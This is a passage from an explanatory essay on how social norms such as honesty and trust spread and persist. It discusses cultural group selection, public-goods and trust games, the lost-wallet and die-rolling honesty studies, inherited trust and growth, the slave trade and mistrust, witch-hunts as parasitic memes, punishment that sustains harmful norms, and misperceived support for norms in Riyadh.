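Claire El Mouden and colleagues raised a more technical problem in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (2014). They applied the Price equation, used in the previous section's example of the two villages, to culture. In this version, a person's fitness is the number of learners who take up their norm, rather than the number of offspring they leave. Selection therefore favours cultural variants with high *cultural fitness*, which may not increase genetic fitness or benefit the group.

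A healer might have one child and thirty apprentices, all of whom adopt her custom of lavish funerals, while a farmer has four children who adopt his custom of cheap ones. The farmer has four times the healer's genetic fitness, but her custom gains about thirty followers and his gains four, so lavish funerals spread even if they make the whole village poorer.

So researchers who model group selection have to show, not just assume, that a group's wealth or military strength leads more people to learn its norms. This problem didn't arise in the two-village example because it counted children and imitators together. In many cases, more people may learn a richer group's norms because they migrate to it, but researchers have to check whether this happens.

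The same objection applies to explanations based on individual gain, because the apprentices may lose by adopting the healer's custom. El Mouden and colleagues expect genetic evolution to favour minds that resist norms harmful to genetic fitness. Gintis thought such resistance would be difficult, because nothing marks a norm as altruistic. El Mouden and colleagues also argue that much cultural change doesn't come from selection, since people alter norms as they learn them and pass them on. The fishermen of Alanya would be an example.

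### Do people cooperate when it cannot pay?

Researchers often cite anonymous, one-time games between strangers as evidence that people cooperate more than self-interest can explain. Many players contribute even though nobody can repay or punish them.

Critics reply that many of these players are confused. In the standard game, the most profitable contribution is zero, so every mistake looks like generosity. Researchers can check for confusion by telling participants that the other players are computers, which can't benefit from anyone's kindness. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most people still seemed confused about the payoffs when they played with computers. Contributions fell fastest when players could see their own earnings, and more than half the participants said they wanted to make as much money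 as possible. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West found that learning from one's own earnings also best explains how quickly contributions fell in 237 earlier games.

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made participants pass a quiz before playing. By their measure, only 2.5% of participants in one experiment and 4% in another still misunderstood the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) countered that 74% of participants in the second experiment got an earlier comprehension question wrong even after passing the quiz.

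The share of participants who seem to understand a game depends on how researchers measure understanding. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants reported that they hadn't fully understood the task, and leaving them out didn't change the results. But people can misunderstand a game without knowing it. *Is intuition really cooperative?* tested participants' understanding and found that only 43% of those given short instructions recognized the conflict between their own interest and the group's. With longer instructions that included numerical examples, the figure fell to 32%.

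Another objection is that players understand the game but apply a caution that makes sense elsewhere. If cheating gains 12 units and getting caught loses 120 in future help, cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is below 10%. People who are rarely that sure of getting away with it may learn to play safe, and do the same in a laboratory where nobody can catch them. Cognition and Culture's *A deflationary approach to economic games* summarizes a paper in which Rolf Kümmerli and colleagues proposed a simpler kind of caution, arguing that people avoid extreme choices such as giving nothing.

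If the objection about caution is right, people still have a motive to be honest, but the explanation for it changes. Someone who stays honest out of habit when cheating is safe has internalized the norm in Kelly's sense, even if the habit formed because honesty is usually in their interest. The objection about confusion is more damaging, because a confused player may not be trying to cooperate at all. Even so, Maxwell Burton-Chellew, one of the main critics, cautions in the University of Oxford's *Confusion about money* that his results show only that these games can't demonstrate altruism, not that people are selfish. The lost-wallet experiment avoids the problem of confusion, since a receptionist who finds a wallet knows what returning it means. But it can't show whether the norm of returning wallets spread through competition between groups or because individuals gained from it.

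### Evidence that could separate the accounts

These explanations can be tested where power shifts inside a group while its neighbours stay the same. If norms depend on bargaining power, they should soon change in favour of whoever has gained it, whereas if they depend on competition between groups, they should change only once they affect how the group does against others. Among the Suri of East Africa, young men acquired guns and wealth, and the institutions that elders had used to keep order decayed. In East Asia, norms of respect for elders have weakened as older people have lost authority. Both cases fit the bargaining explanation, but neither isolates the effect of bargaining power, because much else was changing too.

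Another test is whether groups copy a neighbour's better rules when doing so would hurt their own leaders. By one historical account, Tsar Nicholas I of Russia blocked factories and railways because he feared that workers gathered in cities would organize against him. Harmful rules can also spread by copying. After Reconstruction, legislatures in the American South copied one another's segregation laws, which served those in power and oppressed Black citizens. A defender of group selection can answer that badly run societies eventually lose, though this may take centuries.

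The herders in Kenya are harder for the bargaining account to explain. Peace would benefit nearly everyone there, yet their norms encourage raids on other peoples. An explanation based on individual interests would have to identify who gains from the raids and has the power to keep them going.

The two processes can also work in sequence, with self-interest shaping the rules and competition between groups then spreading them. In ancient China, the statesman Shang Yang reformed the state of Qin to weaken the slave-owning aristocracy and strengthen the landlords he advised. The reforms also let Qin mobilize its resources on a new scale, and it later conquered its neighbours.

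Competition between groups should favour norms that serve the group, while bargaining favours norms that serve whoever can enforce them. Respect for elders could be either kind of norm. Kurnai elders in Australia told boys to obey the old men and to live peaceably with their friends, so the same teaching helped both the elders and the group. How much everyone else gains depends on how much their interests overlap with those of the people in charge. Under the Incas, a labour tax called the *mit'a* enriched the king and the priests but also supported building projects and a postal service. The Spanish kept the tax but used it to send a seventh of the men from the communities it covered to the silver and mercury mines, and the revenue went to the crown.

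## How trust makes cooperative norms pay

A shopkeeper who can't trust her staff pays for cameras and counts the till every evening. If she can't trust her suppliers either, she inspects each delivery and pays a lawyer to write the contracts. Norms of honesty save this money and work, and people who follow them can share in the savings if others can tell they are honest. This gives people a reason to be honest even in a single deal with a stranger.

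Suppose a deal with a new supplier would bring the two sides a combined gain of 100. If the buyer doesn't trust the supplier and inspecting the goods costs 30, the gain falls to 70. If inspection costs 120, they don't trade and lose the whole 100. Losses from deals that never happen are hard to measure because nobody records them, but they may be larger than the losses from inspection. *Inherited Trust and Growth* (Algan and Cahuc, 2010) quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who thought a lack of mutual confidence could plausibly explain much of the world's economic backwardness.

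### The trust game

Economists study trust with a game for two people. In a common version, Ann starts with 10 units of money and Bob with none. Ann can send Bob any part of her money, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. Bob then decides how much to give back. If Ann sends all 10, Bob has 30, and if he returns 15, both end up with more than if she had sent nothing. But Bob earns most by keeping all 30. If Ann expects him to do that, she keeps her 10 units, and the pair miss out on another 20.

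The game separates trust from trustworthiness. The amount Ann sends shows how far she trusts Bob, although it also depends on her generosity and her attitude to risk. The amount Bob returns shows how trustworthy he is. Ann gains only if he returns more than a third of what he receives, so teaching people to trust without teaching others to repay them would make them easier to exploit.

People may also trust some partners and not others. In *Trust and strength of family ties*, Ermisch, Gambetta and colleagues followed up an earlier finding that people with strong family ties are more distrustful of strangers. They used a version of the game in which players either trust or don't, and changed the payoffs to create a low-trust and a high-trust environment. As they expected, the link with family ties reappeared only in the high-trust environment. Comparing the two environments also let them rule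 out that distrustful people simply end up in close families.

Algan and Cahuc note that in many traditional societies people trust their own group a lot and outsiders very little, which keeps markets small. Large markets need generalized trust, the expectation that strangers will mostly follow shared rules.

### Why honest people get better offers

People who deal with each other repeatedly can benefit from being honest, as the previous section showed. The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and the economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), argued that people can also benefit from being honest in a one-off deal that nobody can enforce.

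Imagine a woman who keeps agreements only when it benefits her. A possible partner who knows this expects her to cheat him, so he doesn't offer her the deal. Promising to behave won't help, because she would still gain by breaking the promise. An honest woman gets the offer because she would keep the agreement even when she could gain by cheating. She earns less from the deal than she would by cheating, but she wouldn't have been offered it if she weren't honest.

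Gauthier called such people "constrained maximizers". They pursue their own interests but keep agreements only with people they expect to do the same, so known cheats can't exploit them. He assumed people are "translucent", meaning others can judge their character imperfectly but better than by guessing. Frank emphasized emotions. Someone who would feel guilty about cheating can't switch the guilt off when a good opportunity comes along, and signs of emotion such as blushing are hard to fake.

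Here is an example with numbers. A kept deal pays each side 4, cheating an honest partner pays 6, and having no deal pays 1. The partner is honest and turns away anyone he recognizes as a cheat, which he manages with probability *d*. If he never mistakes honest people for cheats, then on average

an honest person earns 4, and a cheat earns *d* × 1 + (1 − *d*) × 6 = 6 − 5*d*.

Honesty earns 4, and cheating earns 6 − 5*d*, where *d* is the share of cheats that partners spot. Honesty therefore earns more when *d* is above 0.4. Cheating earns 5 if partners spot 20% of cheats and 3 if they spot 60%.

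### When cheats are hard to spot

Real partners also turn away some honest people. If they do so with probability *f*, an honest person earns 4 − 3*f*, and honesty pays only when

*d* > 0.4 + 0.6*f*.

If partners wrongly reject one honest person in five, they have to spot more than 52% of cheats for honest people to do better than cheats. If they suspect honest people as often as cheats, honest people never do better, however suspicious partners are. This is a serious problem for the argument, because people who try to tell whether a stranger is lying usually do only slightly better than chance. Gossip, references and mutual friends work better, so the argument is more convincing for a village than for an anonymous online market. But villagers also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it hard to tell whether they are honest for Frank's reason or because cheats lose future business.

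Honest people may eventually stop dealing with strangers at all. Suppose nobody can spot cheats in advance, and the victim of a cheat ends up with nothing. If a share *c* of strangers are cheats, an honest person who accepts every deal earns 4(1 − *c*) on average, while one who stays at home earns 1. Accepting every deal is therefore better only if fewer than three quarters of strangers cheat. Above that level, honest people do better to distrust everyone, and they each earn 1 instead of the 4 they could have earned by dealing with each other.

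Honesty is also unlikely to drive out cheating completely. Suppose a person can give up 0.2 units to find out for certain whether a partner is a cheat. Avoiding a cheat saves 1 unit, so checking is worthwhile only if more than 20% of partners are cheats. When cheats become rarer than that, people stop checking, and cheating becomes advantageous again. Frank concluded that honest people and cheats can continue to coexist.

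Frank argues that for most people the easiest way to seem honest is to be honest, because the feelings and habits that others notice are hard to produce at will. This is his answer to the objection that it would be better still to seem honest and then cheat. The answer is plausible for friends and colleagues, but skilled swindlers exist. Frank's argument also explains why high-trust communities might exclude Wentworth's Albert, although they have to recognize him first.

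Another objection is to Gauthier's claim that if it is rational to become someone who keeps agreements, it is also rational to keep them once the deal has begun. Critics accept that the disposition can be beneficial but deny that this makes each honest act rational. A person might benefit from being unable to break promises and still lose by keeping a particular one. The critics seem to be right about self-interest, but their objection doesn't undermine the explanation of honest behaviour, since an honest person keeps the promise without working out whether they will benefit. The objection does mean that people who value honesty only for its benefits may miss some of them, because a careful partner will see them as calculating.

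### Lost wallets and dice

The commitment argument depends on there being people who stay honest when they could profit by cheating. The lost-wallet experiment described in the first section found many of them. In that experiment, which Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues report in *Civic honesty around the globe*, a research assistant walked up to a counter with a transparent card case containing three business cards, a shopping list, a key and, in most conditions, money. He told the employee that he had found it around the corner and was in a hurry, and left. The team counted the emails that reached the owner within 100 days.

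In 38 of the 40 countries, staff reported wallets with money more often than empty ones. The researchers found little support for the selfish explanations they checked. Differences between American states' lost-property laws explained little. Staff who reported wallets weren't keeping the cash, since the wallets the team collected still held more than 98% of it. Survey respondents didn't expect a larger reward for returning more money. Concern for the owner did matter. When the researchers left out the key, which is useful to the owner but not to the finder, the reporting rate fell by 9.2 percentage points.

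The researchers also asked 299 members of the public and 279 academic economists to predict the results for the United States. The table compares their average predictions with the combined results for the United States, Britain and Poland, the three countries where the team also tried the largest sum.

| Money in the wallet | Wallets reported | Public's prediction | Economists' prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
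| None | 46% | 73% | 69% |
| $13.45 | 61% | 65% | 69% |
| $94.15 | 72% | 55% | 66% |

People overestimated how often empty wallets would be returned and underestimated how often full ones would be. If they make the same mistake in business, they will turn down large deals with strangers who would have kept their word.

Reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% across countries, and differences in national income explained little of this variation. Rates were higher in countries whose culture emphasizes moral duties to people outside one's group. Differences between countries are less reliable than the effect of money within each country, partly because email use varies between countries, as the later Chinese experiment showed.

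Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching website at the University of Texas, raises another objection. The assistant who handed in the wallet seemed to have acted honestly, which may have prompted the employee to do the same. This could have raised reporting rates overall, but it can't easily explain why money raised them further, because the assistant behaved the same way in every condition. Some staff may also have reported wallets because handling lost property was part of their job.

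In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, Gächter and Schulz (2016) tested honesty by asking 2,568 students in 23 countries to roll a die twice inside a cup and report the first roll. Students earned one unit of money for reporting a one, two for a two, and so on up to five, but nothing for a six. No one else saw the die, so the researchers couldn't detect individual lies and could only compare each group's reports with what chance would produce.

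The average claim would be 2.5 if all the students were honest and 5 if they all lied as much as possible. If they all bent the rule by reporting the better of their two rolls, it would be 3.47. The researchers ranked countries by an index of corruption, tax evasion and political fraud, using data from at least eight years before the experiment. Students claimed 3.17 on average in countries with little rule-breaking and 3.53 in countries with a lot of it.

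Only honest people have a reason to report a six, and they should roll one a sixth of the time. Multiplying the share of people who reported a six by six estimates the share who were fully honest. This averaged 49% across countries and was lower where rule-breaking was common. The share who lied as much as possible averaged 16% and was unrelated to national rule-breaking. Living among rule-breakers seems to make people more willing to bend a rule, but no more likely to lie as much as possible.

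The estimates for individual countries are rough because, with about 112 students per country, one extra report of a six raises the estimated share of honest people by more than five percentage points. Students also aren't typical of their countries. They were too young to have caused the corruption measured years earlier, but some other difference between countries could have affected both the corruption and their honesty. Gächter and Schulz found a similar pattern when they used limits on rulers' power in the 1890s instead of recent corruption. This makes it less likely that the students' parents caused both, but causes that have lasted for more than a century are still possible.

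### Inherited trust and economic growth

Countries where people trust one another more have higher incomes on average (Sarracino and Slater, 2024, *The trust paradox*). Trust could make countries richer, but safety and wealth could also make people more trusting, and good government could increase both trust and income.

Algan and Cahuc tried to isolate the effect of trust by measuring how much of it people had inherited from earlier generations. International surveys of trust go back only to the 1980s, so they used the descendants of immigrants to the United States. An American survey asks people whether most people can be trusted and where their ancestors came from. If parents pass on trust, Americans whose Italian ancestors arrived early in the 20th century should carry a trace of how trusting Italy was then, and those whose families came later should carry a trace of a later Italy. From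 such differences, Algan and Cahuc estimated how inherited trust changed between 1935 and 2000 for 24 places of origin. They then estimated

income = *a* × inherited trust + *b* × other changing conditions + *F* (country) + *F* (period) + error.

The country term accounts for everything about a country that stays the same, such as its geography, so *a* reflects whether countries grew faster when their inherited trust rose.

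Algan and Cahuc estimated that income per person in 2000 would have been 69% higher in Russia, 17% higher in Italy and 6% higher in Britain if those countries had inherited as much trust as Sweden. They treated Africa as one country and estimated that its income would have been 546% higher. That number is especially doubtful, because most Americans of African descent have ancestors who came as slaves, and their distrust may reflect how America treated them rather than trust inherited from Africa. But the main result did not depend on including Africa. Algan and Cahuc also checked that the link between inherited trust and trust in the home country disappeared when they matched Americans with home countries at random.

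Later work has weakened the case. In *A Comment on "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, Müller, Torgler and Uslaner (2012) pointed out that most of the 1935 estimates rest on tiny samples, though they did not challenge the link with growth. In *A replication of "Inherited Trust and Growth"*, Eder (2018) found that Algan and Cahuc had used different time lags for trust and for initial income, which could bias the result. With consistent lags, trust had no statistically or economically significant effect on income. Trust and wealth are still correlated, but this method no longer gives a strong reason to think that trust caused the wealth.

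### The slave trade and later mistrust

People can also learn mistrust from others. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nunn and Wantchekon argue that the slave trade made suspicion a useful rule of thumb, since neighbours and relatives could be dangerous, and that parents passed it on to their children. In the 1840s a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 former slaves how they had been enslaved. Kidnappers had taken just over 40% of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20%.

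Nunn and Wantchekon combined a 2005 survey of 21,702 people in 17 African countries with estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each ethnic group. Members of the groups that had lost the most people relative to their land area had less trust in relatives, neighbours, local councils, their own ethnic group and other groups. Trust was about 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of exposure to the slave trade. The effect is modest, since exposure accounted for about 1% of the variation in trust in neighbours.

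Groups that were already less trusting might have sold more people into slavery. Distance from the coast helps test this, because traders took more people from groups near the sea. In Africa, groups farther from the coast are more trusting today. In Asia and Europe, where the slave trade did not follow this pattern, distance from the coast doesn't predict trust.

They also asked whether people had inherited mistrust or were reacting sensibly to bad local institutions. Because people keep their beliefs when they move to places with different institutions, the researchers compared the number of slaves taken from a person's ethnic group with the number taken from the place where the person now lives. Both affected trust, but ancestry had at least twice the effect. This suggests that families pass on mistrust. However, part of the effect of ancestry could come from how others treat members of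 heavily enslaved groups, since the researchers found that other people trust these groups less today.

Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. *Narrow and scientific replication* confirmed the result with survey data from 2008, which covered two more countries. Zanella (2025) exactly reproduced the original figures from *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* but could not reproduce some of the central findings with more recent surveys. *Heterogeneous Effects of the Slave Trade on Mistrust in Africa* (Berggreen and Gokmen, 2024) found the effect only in societies that had practised slavery themselves, which fits the idea that mistrust grew where neighbours could sell one another.

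Studies that trace present attitudes to the distant past face a broader criticism. Neighbouring places resemble one another, so maps of two unrelated things can easily seem to match. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables with realistic geographical patterns. Without a correction for geography, 38% of the pairs passed a test that only about 5% should pass. They then re-examined 30 published studies, including this one, with a stricter method and found effects significant at the usual 5% level in only two. They stress that they weren't trying to disprove any particular study, and that a result may be true even if it is too uncertain to confirm.

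Other researchers are looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the same maps and surveys. Cao and Rusch (2025), in *Modern Slavery and Mistrust*, found lower trust in the parts of Romania and India where modern slavery is more common. Casari, Fabbri and Limata (2025), in *Historical Legacies, Slavery, and Trust*, designed experiments with real money to measure how much people trust the descendants of raided communities, of slaves and of slave owners.

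### Can law replace honesty?

Laws can deter cheats who have no conscience. In the example above, cheating earns 2 more than keeping the deal. If courts catch a share *p* of cheats and fine each of them *F*, cheating is unprofitable when *p* × *F* is greater than 2. If courts catch half of the cheats, the fine must be above 4. Neither side then has to judge the other's character, so strangers can trade. The atheist in Wentworth's imaginary debate begins with this answer.

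The theist replies that low-trust societies have laws too. But laws aren't enough, partly because enforcing agreements costs money. The deal in the example is worth 6 units more to the two sides together than having no deal, so they won't make it if the contract and the threat of a lawsuit cost more than that. It's worth paying a lawyer to sell a house, but not to lend a neighbour a ladder. Courts also need evidence, and nobody can prove what a student rolled inside a cup. Gächter and Schulz argue that even very strong institutions can't control every opportunity to cheat. The law itself depends on judges who refuse bribes and witnesses who tell the truth, and a society can't solve that problem just by adding more inspectors.

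Yet good institutions may help produce the honesty they need. Early in the 20th century, Sweden lost a record number of working days to labour disputes. Its leaders then reached an agreement that ended the conflicts and led to the welfare state. Algan and Cahuc suggest that this may be why Swedish Americans inherited more trust in 2000 than in 1935, although they didn't test the explanation. State power can also destroy trust. Nunn and Wantchekon compare the slave trade with communist East Germany, where the secret police often made it safest for people to inform on others, even close friends.

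In a model by the economist Guido Tabellini, trust and law decline together. Parents pass on weaker norms of cooperation, their children vote for weaker enforcement, more people cheat, and the next generation has good reason to trust even less. A society in this model therefore can't rely on law to make up for lost honesty.

Law therefore seems able to replace honesty in large deals that leave evidence, but much less so in small or hidden ones.

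## How harmful norms spread and persist

A norm of honesty can last because honesty saves people money and trouble. But a norm can also last because it spreads easily, because people punish anyone who breaks it, or because everyone wrongly thinks that the others support it. In those cases, its survival is not evidence that it benefits the group. Other norms benefit the group but harm outsiders or the group's weaker members.

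### Claims that spread without helping anyone

Before the dispute over goodness, Wentworth argued that most claims about what is good or bad are probably parasitic memes, which spread because people readily copy them and not because they help anyone. One reason he gave is that value claims are harder to disprove than factual claims. Factual claims are connected to many other facts, so a false one soon conflicts with something else people know. If a man says that a bridge has collapsed, the next driver to cross it will find out that he was wrong. But hardly anything could contradict the claim that eating yellow cherries from Switzerland is especially virtuous. His other reason is that value claims give people a motive to repeat them, since it seems kind to tell others about something that is very good for them when few people know about it.

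Wentworth guessed that most memes are parasites, partly by analogy with genetics. About half of human DNA consists of the remains of transposons, sequences that copied themselves back into the genome whether or not this helped the organism. The analogy shows that parasites can be common, but not how common they are among memes. He also drew on his reading about ageing, where the least reliable papers and posts were nearly always the ones that recommended a diet, supplement or exercise.

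Readers objected that "this supplement prolongs life" is a factual claim. Wentworth agreed that health is a borderline case, and largely accepted one reader's restatement that bad claims spread when people have a reason to care about them and know little else that could contradict them. Another reader thought the demand for answers mattered more, because people keep asking what is healthy whether or not anyone knows, just as they once wondered about the moon, and somebody always offers an answer. A third reader pointed to the delay before a mistake has consequences, which can be decades for longevity advice.

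These corrections make the argument much narrower. "Wash your hands" and "save your money" are value claims that spread the way Wentworth describes and help the people who adopt them. People also find out fairly soon what happens when nobody enforces a rule against theft. His argument gives more reason to distrust norms whose effects are remote or invisible, such as rules about what pleases a god.

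### Witch-hunts as a parasitic meme

Between about 1450 and 1750, European courts tried about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about 45,000 of them. Hofhuis and Boudry (2019), in *‘Viral’ Hunts?*, argue that the beliefs behind these trials were parasitic.

Earlier scholars looked for people who gained from witch hunts, including the clergy, the rich, men, city elites and greedy judges. Others thought the hunts helped the community by relieving tensions. Specialists now mostly reject these explanations. The trials were expensive, and the property of executed witches rarely went to their persecutors. About a quarter of the victims were men, and women often made the accusations. Elites accused other elites, and Catholics accused Catholics. According to the records, people were afraid of witches, and the panics made tensions worse.

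Yet the beliefs look as if someone had designed them to keep the trials going.

| Belief | Effect on a hunt |
|---|---|
| The Devil gives witches the power to do harm | A hailstorm or a dead cow becomes evidence of a crime |
| Witches meet at secret gatherings called sabbats | Every suspect must know other witches |
| Witches can fly | The other witches may live far away |
| Witchcraft is an exceptional crime | Courts may torture suspects without the usual limits, so more of them confess and name others |

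Hofhuis and Boudry propose that nobody designed this combination. Ideas about witches varied from place to place, and some happened to produce larger hunts. Larger hunts attracted more attention, so the ideas behind them spread further, and later hunts added new variations.

The main example is the city of Trier in western Germany and the surrounding region, where witch hunts peaked around 1590. In earlier trials, inquisitors had usually been satisfied with up to 20 names from a suspect, but one suspect in Trier named 60 accomplices. Suppose courts arrest and torture 4% of the people each suspect names. With 20 names, each suspect leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the hunt dies out after about five suspects. With 60 names, each leads to 2.4, and the fifth round alone brings in about 80 people.

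The courts in Trier burned hundreds of people, including the president of the university, who had supervised witch trials. The hunt ruined the city's reputation, and Trier never allowed another on that scale. But news sheets, sermons and treatises spread the story across Europe, and a bishop who had taken part wrote a well-known guide to prosecuting witches. Large sabbats, child witnesses and low standards of proof became more common elsewhere, and cities such as Bamberg and Würzburg held huge hunts. In the province of Holland, however, people who believed in the sabbat at all imagined a small dance with a few witches, and hunts rarely led to more than a few executions.

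If this account is right, the beliefs spread while the communities that acted on them suffered. Competition between groups can't easily explain that, because large panics seldom struck the same place twice and rose and fell too quickly for whole communities to replace one another. Hofhuis and Boudry also reject pure chance as an explanation, because the beliefs fit together too well.

In Nautilus, the philosopher of science Margaret Farrell objects that calling these beliefs selfish memes only restates the fact that they reinforced themselves, which is clear from the use of torture to extract names. She suggests that conformity could have played a large part, and that perhaps only a few people believed there were witches in their own town while the rest went along with them. She also suggests using the mathematical models that researchers apply to epidemics, which don't require the idea of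 a meme. She grants that neither suggestion explains why these particular ideas spread so well.

The theory claims more than that the hunts reinforced themselves. It also predicts that later courts took up the ideas behind large hunts more often than those behind small ones. But Hofhuis and Boudry support this with famous hunts picked in hindsight, and don't count the large hunts whose ideas didn't spread. Data on 553 Central European cities show that courts tended to begin witch trials after printers had published manuals for witch-hunters, and after neighbouring cities had held trials. This fits contagion, but it doesn't test whether larger hunts spread their ideas further. It also suggests a bigger role for deliberate promotion, since the friar Heinrich Kramer published the best-known manual, *The Hammer of Witches*, in 1487 to persuade others to hunt witches. Hofhuis and Boudry reply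 that a long lull followed, and that Kramer barely mentioned the sabbat, the idea that later did most to spread the trials.

The belief in witches also counts against Wentworth's contrast between facts and values, because it was a factual error. It survived because witches supposedly met in secret, so nobody could check, and because it came with an urgent duty to act.

A custom shouldn't be called "parasitic" just because it leads people to have fewer children. Boudry and Hofhuis reject that usage, along with the view that all culture consists of selfish memes. Someone who chooses a monastery or a small family may be getting what they want. The people of Trier, by contrast, wanted safety from witches, but the hunts put them in danger.

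### Punishment can keep any rule in place

Harmful norms don't need to be especially contagious if people punish those who break them. In 1992 Boyd and Richerson published a paper whose title announced that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)" in sizable groups. The reason is simple. Suppose that obeying a rule costs a person *c*, and that each of the other *n* − 1 members of the group takes *p* from anyone who disobeys. Obeying then pays when

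(*n* − 1) × *p* > *c*.

Punishment can make people better off obeying a rule whether or not the rule benefits the group. In a group of 21 people who each take 1 unit from anyone who breaks a rule, an offender loses 20 units to the others. Everyone therefore does better to obey any rule that takes less than 20 units to follow, whether the rule is to repair a dam or to burn a tenth of the harvest.

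But people also lose something by punishing, so those who obey the rule and leave the punishing to others do better. Henrich and Boyd (2001) cite the 1992 paper for one solution. If punishers gain more from the good behaviour they enforce than they lose by enforcing it, some people will punish, but they can't become more than a modest share of the group. This works only for rules that produce a benefit, while Boyd and Richerson's other solution works for any rule. It relies on "moralistic" people, who obey, punish anyone who disobeys, and punish anyone who fails to punish. Once nearly everyone behaves this way, nobody gains by stopping.

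A well-enforced rule takes little effort to maintain because few people break it. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) builds on the fact that punishers lose very little compared with other people when there is hardly anyone to punish. Conscience can have a similar effect to punishment. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis, 2001) presents a model of genetic and cultural change in which norms that make both individuals and the group worse off can be stable.

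These models show that a harmful norm could last once it is common, but not that people would enforce one. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, tested whether people would, using 232 students in Melbourne. They changed the usual common-pot game so that contributing no longer helped the group. In each of 20 rounds, four players received 30 units each and could put up to 20 of them into the pot. In one version, each unit in the pot paid 0.2 to every player, or 0.8 in total, so the group lost a fifth of each contribution. If everyone contributed 20, each player ended the round with 26 units instead of 30. In the other version, each unit paid 0.25 to every player, so the group neither gained nor lost. In some groups, players could also punish each other by paying 1 unit to take 3 from another player.

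| What the group got back per unit | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.4 |

Nearly three quarters of the players who could punish did so at least once, and low contributors received most of the punishment. In the wasteful version, each player lost 10.8 units over the whole game from the extra contributions alone, not counting what players spent on punishing or lost to being punished. That loss was small, and most players still contributed far less than they could have. But players punished the only efficient choice more than any other.

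Players mostly cited fairness or a wish to raise contributions as their reasons for punishing. In a second experiment, 115 people read the instructions for the wasteful game and rated how appropriate each contribution was. They could win $10 by giving the most common answer, so they had to judge what others thought. More than half rated contributing nothing as very inappropriate. Among those who saw records of earlier games with punishment, the people who had seen more punishment gave harsher ratings to contributing nothing.

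The players seem to have brought with them a norm of sharing, or of matching what others give, that usually serves groups well but did harm here. Abbink and colleagues compare this to exchanging Christmas presents, which is generous but often wasteful. Norms usually prescribe actions, because such rules are easy to learn and enforce, so people can keep following them after the consequences change.

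Rewards can have the same effect. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020) found in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* that wasteful contributions rose when players could reward one another.

### When people punish those who cooperate

Punishment can also undermine a useful norm. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thoni and Gachter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the four-player game from the first section, in which contributing does help the group. Each group stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and players again paid 1 unit for every 3 they took away from someone. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This "antisocial punishment" was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities players punished generous people about as severely as free riders.

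| City | Average contribution out of 20, without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Athens contributed more than students in Melbourne when there was no punishment, but less than half as much as the Melbourne students when there was. Punishment clearly or probably raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no reliable difference in the other five. Players tended to contribute less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation of −0.90).

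Revenge explains part of why players punished cooperators. Players who had lost money to punishment in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next, perhaps because they guessed who had punished them. Some may have wanted to come out ahead, or resented people whose generosity made them look bad. Others may have been trying to get fairly generous players to give even more, in which case the label "antisocial" would be unfair.

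Antisocial punishment was harsher where the courts and police were weaker and where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. The study covered only 16 groups of students, so it is hard to tell which features of a society matter. Gintis linked low antisocial punishment to democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China also had little of it.

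Laboratory experiments may also be a poor guide to how people punish norm violations in public. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, staged violations in public and found that bystanders didn't punish serious ones more than minor ones. People worried more about retaliation when the violation was worse. Punishers in the laboratory were anonymous, so they had less reason to fear retaliation. Outside the laboratory, people may be less willing to enforce rules of any kind against those who seem dangerous.

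The 1992 model and these experiments show that firm enforcement of a norm doesn't prove that it benefits the group. They don't show that any particular norm is harmful. Competition between groups may still eliminate harmful norms, but perhaps only over many centuries.

### Norms that few people support

People who privately reject a norm may still obey it because they want others to think well of them. If nobody says what they think, everyone can overestimate how much support the norm has.

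In Saudi Arabia, husbands typically decided whether their wives worked. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues (2020) asked 500 young men in Riyadh whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and then asked them to guess how many of the other men in the room had agreed. The men came from the same neighbourhoods, and many knew one another. About 87% agreed, but on average the men guessed that only about 63% had.

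The researchers then told half of the men the true figure for their group. All the men then chose between an online gift card and a free service that would help their wives find jobs. About 23% of the men who hadn't heard the figure chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. More of the informed men's wives had also had interviews, but the difference in employment was too small to be reliable.

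The men could have exaggerated their support to please the researchers, but that wouldn't explain why learning about other men's answers changed what they did. The experiment shows that men followed the norm partly because they were mistaken about who supported it. It doesn't show that this mistake was the main thing keeping women at home, since most informed men still took the gift card, and the men were young and lived in the capital.

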